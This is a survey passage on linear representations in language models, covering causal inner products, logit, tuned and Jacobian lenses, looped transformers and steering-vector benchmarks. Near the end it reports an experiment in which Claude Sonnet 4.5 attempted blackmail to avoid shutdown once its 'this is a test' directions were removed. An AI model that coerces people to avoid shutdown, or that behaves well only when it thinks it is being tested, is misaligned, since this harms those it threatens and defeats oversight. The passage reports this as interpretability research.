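The definition of a concept's direction for intervening uses pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The two contexts must lead to different predictions about the target concept but not about any concept that can vary independently of it. Park and colleagues call such concepts causally separable. Language and gender are causally separable, for example, because English and French each have a word for a king and a word for a queen. If the states for all such pairs differ along a single direction s, then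 s is the concept's direction for intervening. Adding s to the state raises the probability of "queen" relative to "king" without changing the probability of "King" relative to "king". This means that s · r must be positive when r is the target concept's reading direction and zero when r is the reading direction of any causally separable concept.

The two directions can differ. For example, suppose a model has four tokens and two-dimensional states, with unembedding vectors (0, 0) for "king", (1, 0) for "queen", (1, 1) for "King" and (2, 1) for "Queen". The reading direction is then (1, 0) for gender and (1, 1) for capitalisation.

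| Vector added to n | Change in log P(queen) − log P(king) | Change in log P(King) − log P(king) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), which reads gender | +1 | +1 |
| (1, −1) | +1 | 0 |

Adding the vector used to read gender also makes the model more likely to capitalise. To change only gender, an experimenter has to add (1, −1).

Park and colleagues connect the two directions through a causal inner product. An inner product is a rule for computing lengths and angles, and theirs is ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv, where the matrix M makes the reading directions of causally separable concepts perpendicular. They prove that, if there are enough separable concepts to span the whole space, multiplying a reading direction by M gives the direction for intervening. In the example, M has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), and it turns (1, 0) into (1, −1). For a real model, they estimate M as the inverse of the covariance matrix of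 all the unembedding vectors. This assumes that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing its gender, for example, reveals little about its language.

They tested this on LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts. For all but one, thing⇒part, the differences between paired words lined up with the concept's average direction much better than differences between random words did. The French⇒Spanish direction separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the male⇒female direction did not. When they multiplied the male⇒female direction by M and added enough of the result to the state after "Long live the", "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word.

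They also cited as evidence that most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the estimated inner product. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that such right angles appear practically everywhere, even where they should not. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) summarise the reason in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Directions in high-dimensional spaces tend to be nearly perpendicular anyway, and whitening, a rescaling that evens out variation in all directions, can produce the same effect. Multiplying by an inverse covariance matrix amounts to whitening. The tests on passages and next words are therefore better evidence for the concept directions than the right angles are.

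An intervention that is correct in this sense can still have side effects. Suppose the example had a fifth token with the unembedding vector (3, 0). Adding (1, −1) would raise its logit by 3 and that of "queen" by only 1. Adding it enough times would make the fifth token the most likely one, even though the logit difference between "king" and "King" never changed. Keeping these logit differences fixed therefore does not keep the probabilities fixed. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of the earlier work, in which three of the four took part, in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*. When they added a vector used to detect whether a verb is in the third person in Gemma-3-4B, part of the probability went to the unrelated word "to".

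These results concern the state that enters the softmax. Park, Choe and Veitch say they do not address intermediate layers, where researchers usually apply steering vectors and SAEs.

### The choice of coordinates

Carlini and colleagues recovered the widths of ada and babbage, and also their unembedding matrices up to multiplication by an unknown square matrix. More queries would not have determined that unknown matrix, because multiplying every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A and every final state by the inverse of Aᵀ leaves all logits, and therefore all probabilities, unchanged.

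In the four-token example, let A have the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). The unembedding vectors of "queen" and "King" become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a state (n₁, n₂) becomes (n₁, n₁ + n₂). The logits do not change, but the reading directions for gender and capitalisation, which were 45 degrees apart (cosine 0.71), are now perpendicular (cosine 0). No test of the model's outputs could show which angle is right. The new coordinates are more practical, because the vector that changes gender alone is now (1, 0), the same as the vector that reads gender. The causal inner product in the old coordinates is the ordinary inner product in the new ones.

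Interpretability researchers often compute the cosine between a steering vector and a probe, which is a linear function trained on labelled examples to read a property from a state. Yao and colleagues object that probes and steering vectors change in different ways when the coordinates change. They prove that no rule can convert one into the other consistently in all coordinates without a choice of inner product. The cosine is therefore informative only if there is a reason for using that inner product. Yao and colleagues also list properties that don't depend on the inner product, including the number of dimensions that a set of states spans and whether two subspaces intersect.

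Whether word-pair differences are parallel also belongs on that list, because an invertible matrix keeps parallel vectors parallel. Consistent with this, the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports a theorem that, under certain conditions, such linear properties hold either in all models with the same output distribution or in none. If so, whether a concept has a direction at this layer depends on which distribution the model has learned. The linear output layer alone does not determine this, because models with the same output layer can learn different distributions.

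Inside the network, normalisation leaves less freedom to change coordinates. In a transformer without it, one could multiply the whole residual stream by any invertible matrix S, provided that every sublayer undoes S when it reads and applies S when it writes. With RMSNorm, this fails for most matrices. For example, RMSNorm turns the state (1, 7) into (0.2, 1.4). If S doubles the second entry, the state becomes (1, 14), RMSNorm turns it into (0.1, 1.41), and halving the second entry gives (0.1, 0.71). The sublayer therefore receives a vector half as long as before. This factor differs between states, so no fixed change to the weights can compensate for it.

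The rotations that Elhage and colleagues described avoid this problem, as do reflections, because both preserve lengths. Carlini and colleagues prove that both transformations preserve the outputs of any RMSNorm transformer, provided that the new weights account for the learned factors of each normalisation. For LayerNorm, the transformation must also leave the vector (1, 1, …, 1) unchanged or reverse it, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries. Both transformations preserve angles, so cosines between vectors in the residual stream stay the same. These cosines are therefore well defined, but they may not be the right measure of how similar two concepts are.

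Other parts of the network can be changed in more ways than the stream without affecting what the model computes. An attention head computes its weights from products of a query and a key. In ordinary dot-product attention, one can multiply all queries by any invertible matrix and undo this in the keys. Yao and colleagues conclude that cosines between keys are not properties of the function the model computes. They accept that the angles are facts about the particular weights training produced, but ask for evidence that the angles recur across training runs before anyone draws a more general conclusion from them.

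### The claim that architecture forces linear features

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) makes the most ambitious argument from the linear output layer. It holds that probes and SAEs succeed as "a consequence of architectural necessity". This account is meant to complement *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), which attributes linear representations to next-token training and gradient descent.

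They make four assumptions about the transformer:

- Each layer adds its output to the residual stream.
- Two components act on the stream as linear maps, namely the unembedding matrix and the matrices with which an attention head turns what it reads from a token into what it writes.
- The same weights apply at every token position.
- The logits are the unembedding matrix times the last state, W_U h.

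A feature, in their terms, is any function f that assigns a value to each context c, such as the country a text is about. They call a feature communicable if it meets two conditions. At least two different contexts must share a value, as "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" do. And a linear interface must be able to recover the value. For the output layer, this means that there is a fixed vector φ with

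φᵀ W_U h(c) = g(f(c)) for every context c

where g turns the feature's values into numbers. (One has to add that g gives different values different numbers, since otherwise φ = 0 would make every feature communicable.)

By the Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem, every communicable feature has a context-independent subspace that contains the part of the state relevant to it. The proof combines φ and W_U into one vector, w = W_Uᵀφ, so that the feature's readout is w · h(c). If the feature has the same value in two contexts, its readout is the same in both, so their states can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. Each state therefore splits into a part that determines the readout and a part perpendicular to w that does not affect it. The parts that determine the readout across all contexts span the subspace.

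The theorem is correct if the first part is required to lie along w, which makes the subspace a single line. Without this requirement, any vector perpendicular to w could be moved from one part to the other, so the split is not unique, although Saurez and colleagues say it is. The theorem adds little to the definition of "communicable", because if one fixed vector reads a feature in every context, only the component along that vector affects the reading. The proof does not use the additive stream or attention, and it would hold for any collection of vectors, including the states of an untrained network.

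The architecture guarantees that differences between token logits are communicable, but it doesn't establish whether features such as sarcasm or the country a text is about are. Including W_U in the definition doesn't settle this either, because when W_U has full rank, as Carlini and colleagues found in the larger models they examined, a suitable φ can produce any vector w. "Communicable through the output layer" then means only that some linear probe can read the feature, whether or not the model uses it for its predictions.

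Saurez and colleagues give a reason to expect such features. A model has far more tokens than dimensions, so the tokens' directions cannot all be perpendicular. They argue that, because tokens share attributes and few features matter in any one context, the optimal solution is to build each token's vector from a smaller set of shared feature directions. This is plausible, but it describes what a well-trained model would do. The limit on dimensions does not by itself require shared features, since 32,000 random unembedding vectors with nothing meaningful in common would also satisfy it.

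Before the last layer, MLP blocks also read the state, and they can detect features that no linear probe can. Suppose a feature is present in the states (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and absent in (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The two states with the feature average to (0, 0), as do the two without it, so no linear function can separate the pairs. Two neurons can separate them, because ReLU(h₁ + h₂) + ReLU(−h₁ − h₂) is 2 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent. A model could carry a feature in this form through many layers and convert it for the output only at the end. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem may not cover features that work through nonlinear gating. They give the computation of attention weights as an example, but MLP blocks make the exception much larger.

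Their fourth assumption leaves out the final normalisation. An appendix partly repairs this by showing that LayerNorm sends a feature's fixed direction to another fixed direction, unless the original was a multiple of (1, 1, …, 1). But the feature's strength still changes by a factor that depends on the context. RMSNorm, for example, turns (2, 2) into (1, 1) and (2, 14) into (0.2, 1.4), so a first entry of 2 becomes 1 in one context and 0.2 in another. The definition of "communicable" requires the same number in every context with the same feature value, so a feature that meets it before normalisation will usually fail it afterwards. A probe that only checks whether the number is positive would still work, but the theorem does not cover such probes.

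Saurez and colleagues present their framework as a theoretical foundation for steering. They show that adding a vector d to the state changes each token's logit by w_t · d. This is correct for the last state if one ignores normalisation, but it does not cover vectors added in the middle of the network. Being able to read a feature does not imply being able to steer with it, even at the output. In the four-token example, adding the vector that reads gender also changed capitalisation. In earlier layers, a probe may read a component that later sublayers remove or do not use, and changing that component would then have no effect on the output.

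Their results on trained models show that useful directions often exist. In LLaMA3-8B, they used the model's internal vectors for class names such as "mammal" to sort animals into six classes, with no further training. The best attention head reached 84% accuracy. In GPT-2 small, which satisfies the same assumptions, the best head reached 25%, compared with about 17% for guessing. GPT-2 small may not represent the classes well, since its own answers were right only 35% of the time. In any case, the assumptions do not predict which features a given model will represent as directions.

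### Replacing the output layer

Saurez and colleagues also tested what happens without a linear output layer. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, where numbers start again from 0 after 96. For example, 3 divided by 2 is 50, because 2 × 50 = 100, which is 3 more than 97. They used an MLP as the output head instead of an unembedding matrix. They also trained a linear probe on the final states that the MLP received, without letting the probe's training influence the transformer.

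The MLP head reached about 95% accuracy on validation data, while the linear probe reached about 20%. Guessing would give about 1%, so the probe could recover some of the answer, but far from all of it. Earlier work had found that transformers trained on modular arithmetic tend to arrange the numbers in a circle, which turns addition into rotation. The circle did not appear in this run, but it did with other random seeds, and in those runs the linear probe also succeeded.

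The experiment shows that when the output head doesn't require the answer to be linearly readable in the final state, a transformer trained by gradient descent can solve a task without making it so. A nonlinear head doesn't prevent linear structure, though, since circles appeared in some runs.

The comparison is less informative than it looks for an ordinary output layer, because that layer is itself a linear readout of the final state. If a model with such a layer reaches 95% accuracy, a linear function can necessarily read the correct answer from the final state 95% of the time. This need not be true of concepts other than the answer the model was trained to give.

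The result also complicates the wider claim about transformers. In the network with the MLP head, the last step is a matrix multiplication and therefore still linear, yet the states just before the MLP were poorly readable. Like those states, every intermediate state of a standard transformer has nonlinear steps between it and the output. The analogy is imperfect, because a plain MLP head lacks the residual connections that carry each intermediate state of a standard transformer forward to the output.

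We cannot tell from one small task how often this happens in language models. The argument from limited dimensions relies on attributes that many words share, such as gender or tense. Division modulo 97 has no such attributes, no synonyms and only 97 possible answers. A language model has to predict tens of thousands of different tokens from the same kind of state, which may or may not favour linear structure much more strongly. Testing this would require training language models that differ only in their output head and comparing how well linear probes read their intermediate layers.

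## The logit lens: when intermediate states can be read as words

The architecture does not guarantee that the logit lens will decode an intermediate state into sensible words. Only testing can show whether it does, and the results differ across models and layers.

### Early results from GPT-2

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, applying it to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. In the first layers, the most likely word was often nonsense or a loose guess of the right grammatical type. In later layers, the probabilities moved fairly steadily towards the final prediction, often coming close to it by the middle of the network. After "model with 175", for example, the lens gave "million" in earlier layers, while the model's final prediction was a comma and the actual text continued with "billion". The token that the model had just read was almost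 never the most likely one, even after the first layer.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, used the lens to follow how models answer simple questions, counting only those the models answered correctly. When they asked GPT-2 Medium for the capital of Poland, the lens gave mostly fragments up to layer 14, "Poland" in layers 15 to 18, and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on. They found similar stages when models capitalised words or put verbs into the past tense, and the pattern was clearer in larger models.

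They also tested whether the step that switched "Poland" to "Warsaw" would work elsewhere. They took the output of the MLP block that produced the switch and substituted it for the outputs of several MLP blocks while the model processed a meaningless prompt, such as "table mug free China" repeated. Although these prompts gave no cue to name a capital, the right city rose from about tenth to about third place on average, and it came first in 21% of cases. The step they had found with the lens therefore works for other countries too, though not reliably.

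### Models on which the lens fails

The lens worked much less well on GPT-Neo, a family of open models that followed GPT-2. In 2021 nostalgebraist tried running each state through the model's last layer before decoding it, which helped only partly. Belrose and colleagues show an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B in which even this version gives nothing interpretable before layer 21 of 32. The ordinary lens also worked poorly on BLOOM, a multilingual model, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half of these two models' layers, the most likely word was often the input token, which nostalgebraist had almost never seen in GPT-2.

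Even when the lens gives plausible words, it can systematically favour some of them. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over many texts and compared them with the average of the model's final predictions. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits. A difference of 4 bits means that the lens typically gives a token about one sixteenth of the probability it should have. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia-160M and the much larger Pythia-12B differ by only 0.0068 bits. A change in the lens's top word from one layer to the next may therefore reflect a fading bias rather than new information about the text.

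All these models share GPT-2's basic design, yet the lens does not work on all of them. This fits Hewitt's view that the design alone does not guarantee a useful reading, and it suggests that readability depends on what a particular model has learned. The comparison is not controlled, however, because the models also differ in their training data and in details such as how they encode word order.

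### The tuned lens

In symbols, the tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues is

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A h + b)

Training keeps the model fixed and adjusts only each layer's matrix A and vector b so that the decoded probabilities match the model's final output as closely as possible. Because the target is the model's own prediction rather than the actual next word, the lens would not improve this match by learning something the model has not learned.

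The correction helped in every model family tested. The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer of the Pythia models and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, and it was much less biased. The coordinates seem to drift gradually, since a correction trained for one layer usually worked almost as well on neighbouring layers. A correction trained on LLaMA-13B also worked on Vicuna-13B, a chat model made by training LLaMA-13B further.

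A trained correction might succeed by exploiting patterns that the model does not use. To check, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's predictions. They then removed the same directions from the model's states and let the model continue. In one layer of Pythia-410M, directions with larger effects on the lens also tended to have larger effects on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

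Still, a lens trained to match the final output may show the answer without the steps leading to it. If a model first identifies Poland and then Warsaw, training rewards the tuned lens for predicting "Warsaw" as early as possible.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic proposed a correction that they calculate from the model's derivatives, without training it to match the output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. To build and use it for a given layer, they proceed as follows:

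1. They run the model on a prompt and record its states.
2. They compute the Jacobian of the final state with respect to the state at the chosen layer. They do this for the final state of the same token and for those of all later tokens, because attention can carry a change forward.
3. They average these matrices over all token positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. The result is a single matrix J for the layer.
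4. To read a new state h, they multiply it by J and then apply the model's own final normalisation and unembedding matrix.

In the notation used for the logit lens, this is

JacobianLens(h) = W_U norm(J h)

If J is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula gives the logit lens. The product W_U J has one row per vocabulary token. Each row is a direction in the chosen layer that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. Researchers can use these directions to intervene on the layer's activations as well as to read them.

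J h can leave out much of what later layers compute, so it is not a forecast of the final state. In the toy model of the first section, the MLP block turns the state (1, 7) into (2, 6), but the Jacobian at that point maps (1, 7) to itself. It omits the block's output completely because the block's input is normalised, so making the whole state slightly longer does not change that input. With many layers and an average over contexts, the omission is no longer exact, but it can still be large.

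This may help explain why the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the model's next token when Gurnee and colleagues compared them on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Through most of the network, it did worse than even the logit lens. They do not consider this a defect, because they want to find concepts the model is working with, which may never appear in its output.

The order was reversed for that purpose. The test used six kinds of prompt in which the model has to work out a known intermediate word that is neither in the text nor the next token. The Jacobian lens found these words most reliably on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step factual questions but large for poetry, arithmetic and multilingual prompts. The tuned lens came last. In one example, the model had to get from an unnamed planet, Mars, to the answer "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color",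 then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but only fragments such as "vah" in earlier layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from about 38% of the way through the network.

In the first third of the network, the tuned lens predicted better than the logit lens mainly because it added the same constant vector b to every state. Its matrix there was close to the identity, and when Gurnee and colleagues removed b, its readings became almost the same as those of the logit lens. A lens can therefore predict better without decoding more of the state.

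### Changing the words that a lens finds

A word read from an intermediate state might play no part in the model's answer. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one word for another inside the model. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the Jacobian lens gave "spider" in intermediate layers. They measured how far the state extended along the directions for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the state unchanged. The answer changed from "8" to "6".

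Over 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate word took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer did. That would be hard to explain if swapping the intermediate word worked because the direction for "spider" already contains some of the direction for "8", and so changed the answer directly.

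They also applied the same swap to different questions about one subject. Swapping France for China, for example, should change the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer, and 101 did so at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. They tended to fail when the original word appeared only weakly in the lens.

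On a typical token, about 25 of the directions behind these effects are active at once, and together they never account for more than 10% of the variance of the states. To see what the rest of the state contributes, Gurnee and colleagues found a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging states from prompts that implied it. They split each direction into a part that a few Jacobian-lens directions could rebuild and a remainder. The first part held 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they also kept the remainder from reintroducing the concept along the lens's directions, swapping it changed the answer in 6% of trials.

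So a lens can miss most of a state and still find what matters for a certain kind of question. It can also find the same word during two tasks when only one of them depends on it. When the model read a Spanish passage, the lens gave "Spanish" whether the task was to name a famous author in that language or to continue the text. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the intermediate state changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

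In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) found a similar difference between token positions in Gemma-3-4B. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model has to identify the state as Texas. The lens could read the state at both "Dallas" and the last token. Replacing it with another state at the city token could redirect up to 92–98% of answers to such questions, but the model did not use it at the last token. Conversely, some vectors steer a model even though the lens shows nothing recognisable in them.

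Which lens gives the better direction also depends on what the experimenter wants to change. Zahedi and colleagues gave the model examples of countries and their capitals and then asked about France. To make it answer "Tokyo", one can swap the direction for France with the direction for Japan at the token "France". This worked for 73% of country pairs with the Jacobian lens's directions and 2% with the logit lens's. For products and the companies that make them, the rates were 45% and 16%. One can also add the direction for "Tokyo" at the last token, where the model is about to answer. There, the logit lens's direction worked for at least 90% of items from layer 7 of 34, while the Jacobian lens's direction reached that rate only from layer 28.

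The logit lens's and the Jacobian lens's directions for the same word were almost perpendicular in early layers and became similar only near the top. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that the residual connections carry the logit lens's direction to the output almost unchanged, so it is suitable for making the model produce a word. The Jacobian lens's direction accounts for what later layers usually do with a change, so it is better for altering the information the model uses to work out its answer.

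### Why one average matrix can serve many contexts

Any smooth network has a Jacobian, even one with random weights, so its existence doesn't show whether the network is linear. The Jacobian also varies from one text to another. An average of very different matrices need not resemble any of them, so it is surprising that averaging the Jacobians over a thousand prompts reveals anything about a new prompt. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that in four open models the average differs markedly from the individual Jacobians.

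Opposite effects cancel when averaged. Suppose each of a model's states has two entries. In the final state, a large first entry makes the model mention France, a positive second entry makes it answer "yes", and a negative second entry makes it answer "no". Half of the prompts are ordinary, and half include an instruction to give the opposite answer. The table shows how the final state changes when one entry of an intermediate state rises by 1.

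| Change in the intermediate state | Effect in an ordinary prompt | Effect with the opposite instruction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 3) | (0, −3) | (0, 0) |

The average matrix turns the intermediate state (1, 4) into (1, 0). The lens shows France but no answer, although in either kind of prompt the second entry has three times as much effect as the first. If only a quarter of the prompts contained the instruction, the average effect of the second entry would be 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 3 = 1.5, and the lens would show "yes" even in prompts where the model is about to answer "no".

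Ostrow and colleagues express this in a formula. For a direction v of length 1,

‖J v‖ = a × ρ_τ × ρ_c

Here a is the average size of the effect that a small change along v has on the final states. The lag coherence ρ_τ is the fraction of that size that remains after averaging over later token positions, and the context coherence ρ_c is the fraction that then remains after averaging over contexts. In the example, which does not involve later positions, the first direction has a = 1 and both coherences are 1. The second has a = 3 but a context coherence of 0, so the lens misses it. A direction that represents a document's topic may have a steady effect over many tokens, whereas the effect of one that represents a part of speech changes from word to word and partly cancels.

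The lens can find important directions that account for little of the variance, because none of the formula's three factors depends on how much the states vary along v. If the first entry in the example is always 1 or −1 and the second is always 4 or −4, the first accounts for only 1/17 (about 6%) of the total variance, but it is the only entry the lens can detect.

Because the formula follows from the definitions, it holds for every network. It identifies which directions survive averaging, but does not explain why a trained language model should have directions that survive and also correspond to words. Ostrow and colleagues found evidence that open models have coherent directions. On text they had not used to build the lens, the directions that the average matrix amplifies most were consistently more coherent than random ones. They tested only one layer per model and built the lenses from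 one dataset.

They also trained two-layer transformers on artificial sequences to control each factor separately. Three hidden variables determined the tokens, and the researchers varied how long each one persisted, how fast it changed, or how often another token reversed its meaning. In nearly all runs, the lens ranked the variables in the order the theory predicted. When a variable's meaning was reversed half the time, an ideal predictor would have a context coherence of 0, but the transformers' coherence was much higher. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may tend to process information the same way across contexts even when the task does not call for it. If language models share this tendency, it would help explain why an average works, but results from two-layer models trained on artificial sequences are weak evidence that they do.

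### What the average misses

Zahedi and colleagues also found a failure in Gemma-3-4B that the theory would lead one to expect. When they repeated their swaps on prompts that asked for antonyms or French translations, the swaps succeeded in no more than 7% of cases with either lens. Copying the whole state from a prompt with the new word worked in 80–88% of cases, so the states contained the necessary information, but the lenses' directions did not capture it. At layer 4, the Jacobian lens ranked a country first or second at its own token, but ranked the words in the other two tasks only about 200th.

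Words with more meanings tended to rank lower. In the dictionary they used, "flat" has 24 senses and "decorative" has one. They attribute this to averaging, because a country's name has much the same effect everywhere, while an ambiguous word's effect depends on the context. They recommend checking that the lens shows a word at its own token before using the word's direction for a swap.

Gurnee and colleagues describe other limits. The lens has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and an idea without a short name may not appear at all. A list of words also doesn't show how the concepts are related. In roughly the first third of the network, the readings are mostly noise, and the researchers don't know whether the lens fails there or there is nothing to read. In the last few layers, the lens mainly gives the next token.

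Anthropic asked an outside interpretability researcher to publicly review the work. The reviewer's team reproduced many of the results on the open model Qwen3.6-27B, averaging over only 25 prompts, and the reviewer found the evidence for readable intermediate steps convincing. But the reviewer also questioned the source of the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens, because versions that counted effects only on the current token did only slightly better than the logit lens in the numerical tests. This suggests that much of the measured gain comes from including later tokens, and less from translating between the coordinates of different layers.

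The reviewer was more cautious about interventions than about readings. Removing an imprecise direction may remove only part of a concept, and steering with it more strongly also adds more of whatever else it contains. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was placed in a staged situation where it could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. After Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. They conclude that recognising the test had helped prevent blackmail. However, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test also fell, from 71% to 3%. The reviewer points out that the intervention may simply have kept the model from writing those words, which would affect the rest of its reasoning. On this view, the lens can suggest explanations but is less able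 to confirm them.

### Looped transformers

Transformers that pass a state through the same layers several times offer another way to separate the effects of training from those of the additive design. Wang and Reid (2026) studied two such models in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times and was trained to predict the next token from the output layer after every pass. Huginn-0125 repeats a block of four layers, 16 times in their tests, and its training loss used only the final output.

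In Ouro, the logit lens worked best at the ends of passes, where training had required readable states. There, its top word matched the actual next token at 64–71% of positions, compared with only 1–7% in the middle of a pass. At the end of the third pass, its top word matched the model's final choice for 92% of tokens, but even one layer before the end of the last pass, agreement with the final output was only 71%.

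Huginn's states were weakly readable at every depth, with a match at 15–25% of positions. Wang and Reid think this is also an effect of training. The number of repetitions varied during training, so the same output layer had to work at many depths, even without an explicit target for each repetition.

They also used these models to test how far an average Jacobian can carry a concept. One prompt asked for the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", without naming Italy. In Qwen3.6-27B, which does not loop, the average effect of a change was already weak across 39 layers, and the top decoded word matched the final output in only 2% of cases, but Italy was still recognisable. Most effects had cancelled and a few consistent directions survived, as the theory of Ostrow and colleagues predicts.

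In Ouro, the same concept survived within a pass but not from one pass to the next, even though the matrix between passes scored better on general measures than Qwen's. Both passes represented Italy, so the information had not disappeared. Wang and Reid explain that each pass ends by turning its results into a form that the output layer can read, and the next pass converts them back nonlinearly. Changing a concept in Ouro therefore requires repeating the intervention in every remaining pass, because each one tends to rebuild the original.

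In Huginn, an average Jacobian was useful over only about two repetitions. With a separate lens for each stretch, the answer "Tokyo" to a question about Japan's capital was readable from the second or third repetition to the last. But Huginn receives the encoded prompt again at every repetition. When this input was cut off halfway through, the answer became unreadable within one or two repetitions, so the model had been recomputing the answer instead of storing it.

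The two models differ in more than their training targets. Only Huginn receives its input repeatedly, and it loops a much smaller block. Wang and Reid therefore do not attribute every difference between the models to training. The contrast within Ouro is easier to interpret, because the same weights and additive updates produce states that are readable at the end of a pass and mostly unreadable in the middle.

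## Steering vectors: when an added vector has the intended effect

Researchers say a steering vector "works" when it shifts a model's behaviour on average, when it shifts most individual answers, or when it does better than prompting or further training. A vector can do one of these without the others. Suppose a vector raises the probability of the wanted answer by 30 percentage points on 70% of prompts and lowers it by 20 points on the rest. The average probability rises by 15 points, but the vector has the opposite of the intended effect on 30% of prompts, and a one-line instruction might have done better on every prompt.

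### Average effects and individual answers

Turner and colleagues showed in 2023 that adding the difference between two prompts' states could change what GPT-2-XL wrote about, such as by making it bring up weddings. In about an hour of trying, they found no vector that made the model write French. Another researcher soon found one by adding together 56 differences made from sentences that switch from English to French partway through. In GPT-2-XL it still worked at 0.8 of its original strength, but not at half. The resulting French made little sense, though the unsteered model's French was no better. A failed search therefore doesn't show that no vector exists, and whether a vector works may depend on how it was built and how strongly it is added.

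Later, larger tests confirm the average effect. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) built vectors for 12 short tasks, such as naming a country's capital or forming a plural, in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Steering raised average accuracy by 25 to 41 percentage points, depending on the model, and almost never lowered the average for a task.

Steering is less reliable for individual answers. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* found that the same vector can shift the model's output in the intended direction on some inputs and in the opposite direction on others, and that some behaviours hardly respond to steering. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for the cause in the data used to make the vectors, testing Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-option questions about an assistant's behaviour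 and personality. Two properties of the training data predicted how reliably a behaviour could be steered.

One property is how well the individual differences agree with the vector made from them. In the toy model with "hot" and "cold", the two pairs of prompts give the differences (2, −3) and (2, 1), which average to v = (2, −1). Their cosines with v are 0.87 and 0.60, where 1 would be full agreement. The other property is how well v separates the two kinds of example. The dot products of the states with v are 5 and 7 for the heat prompts and −2 and 4 for the cold ones, so the groups do not overlap, but their closest members are only 1 apart. An experimenter can compute both measures before steering anything.

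Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The correlations fit this explanation, but they could also arise because the pairs of examples are noisy or because the model barely represents the behaviour in any form. The evidence also comes from one model answering questions with two options, which is an easier setting than free writing.

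### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Hewitt proposed asking whether steering works better than prompting. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025, compares the two on many concepts. The model is given ordinary instructions and has to work a given concept into its answers. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) describes the scoring. Each answer gets one score for including the concept, one for following the instruction and one for fluency, and the overall score is their harmonic mean, which runs from 0 to 2. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while a zero on any of the three gives 0, so a vector that makes the model repeat the concept and ignore the instruction scores 0 overall.

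Prompting came first on AxBench and fine-tuning second. Steering with a difference of means scored much lower, and steering with SAE features scored lower still. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark for steering across languages, also summarises the AxBench result as prompting generally performing best. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) checked its own version of the prompting baseline, in which another language model wrote a separate prompt for each concept, with an average length of 93 tokens. This version scored 1.079 on Gemma-2-9B, just over half the maximum.

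Some later replies improve the vectors. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) note in *What Drives Representation Steering?* that vectors found by training have outperformed differences of means and become competitive with prompting and fine-tuning. The study of sparse query features used AxBench's scoring to test steering towards six levels of a scheme for classifying learning tasks. On the "Understand" level, a difference-of-means vector scored 0.752, an optimised dense method 0.907 and the study's own sparse method 0.950, so most of the gain on that level did not require sparse features. All methods scored below 0.51 on "Remember", which requires the model to stop elaborating.

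*Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform the simple baselines. For each feature, it tries 20 strengths between 100 and 575 and keeps the best one. For prompting, which has no strength to choose, it reports the average over the same 20 instructions. Choosing a strength per feature is reasonable because features need different strengths. But if the same answers are used both to choose the strength and to score it, the comparison favours steering, because the best of 20 noisy averages tends to be higher than its true value.

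AxBench therefore gives good reason to doubt that simple steering vectors are the best way to control a model, at least for adding concepts to answers. It provides less evidence about whether additive interventions work at all, because a method can score well below a good prompt and still have a real effect that needs explaining.

### Steering without a readable answer

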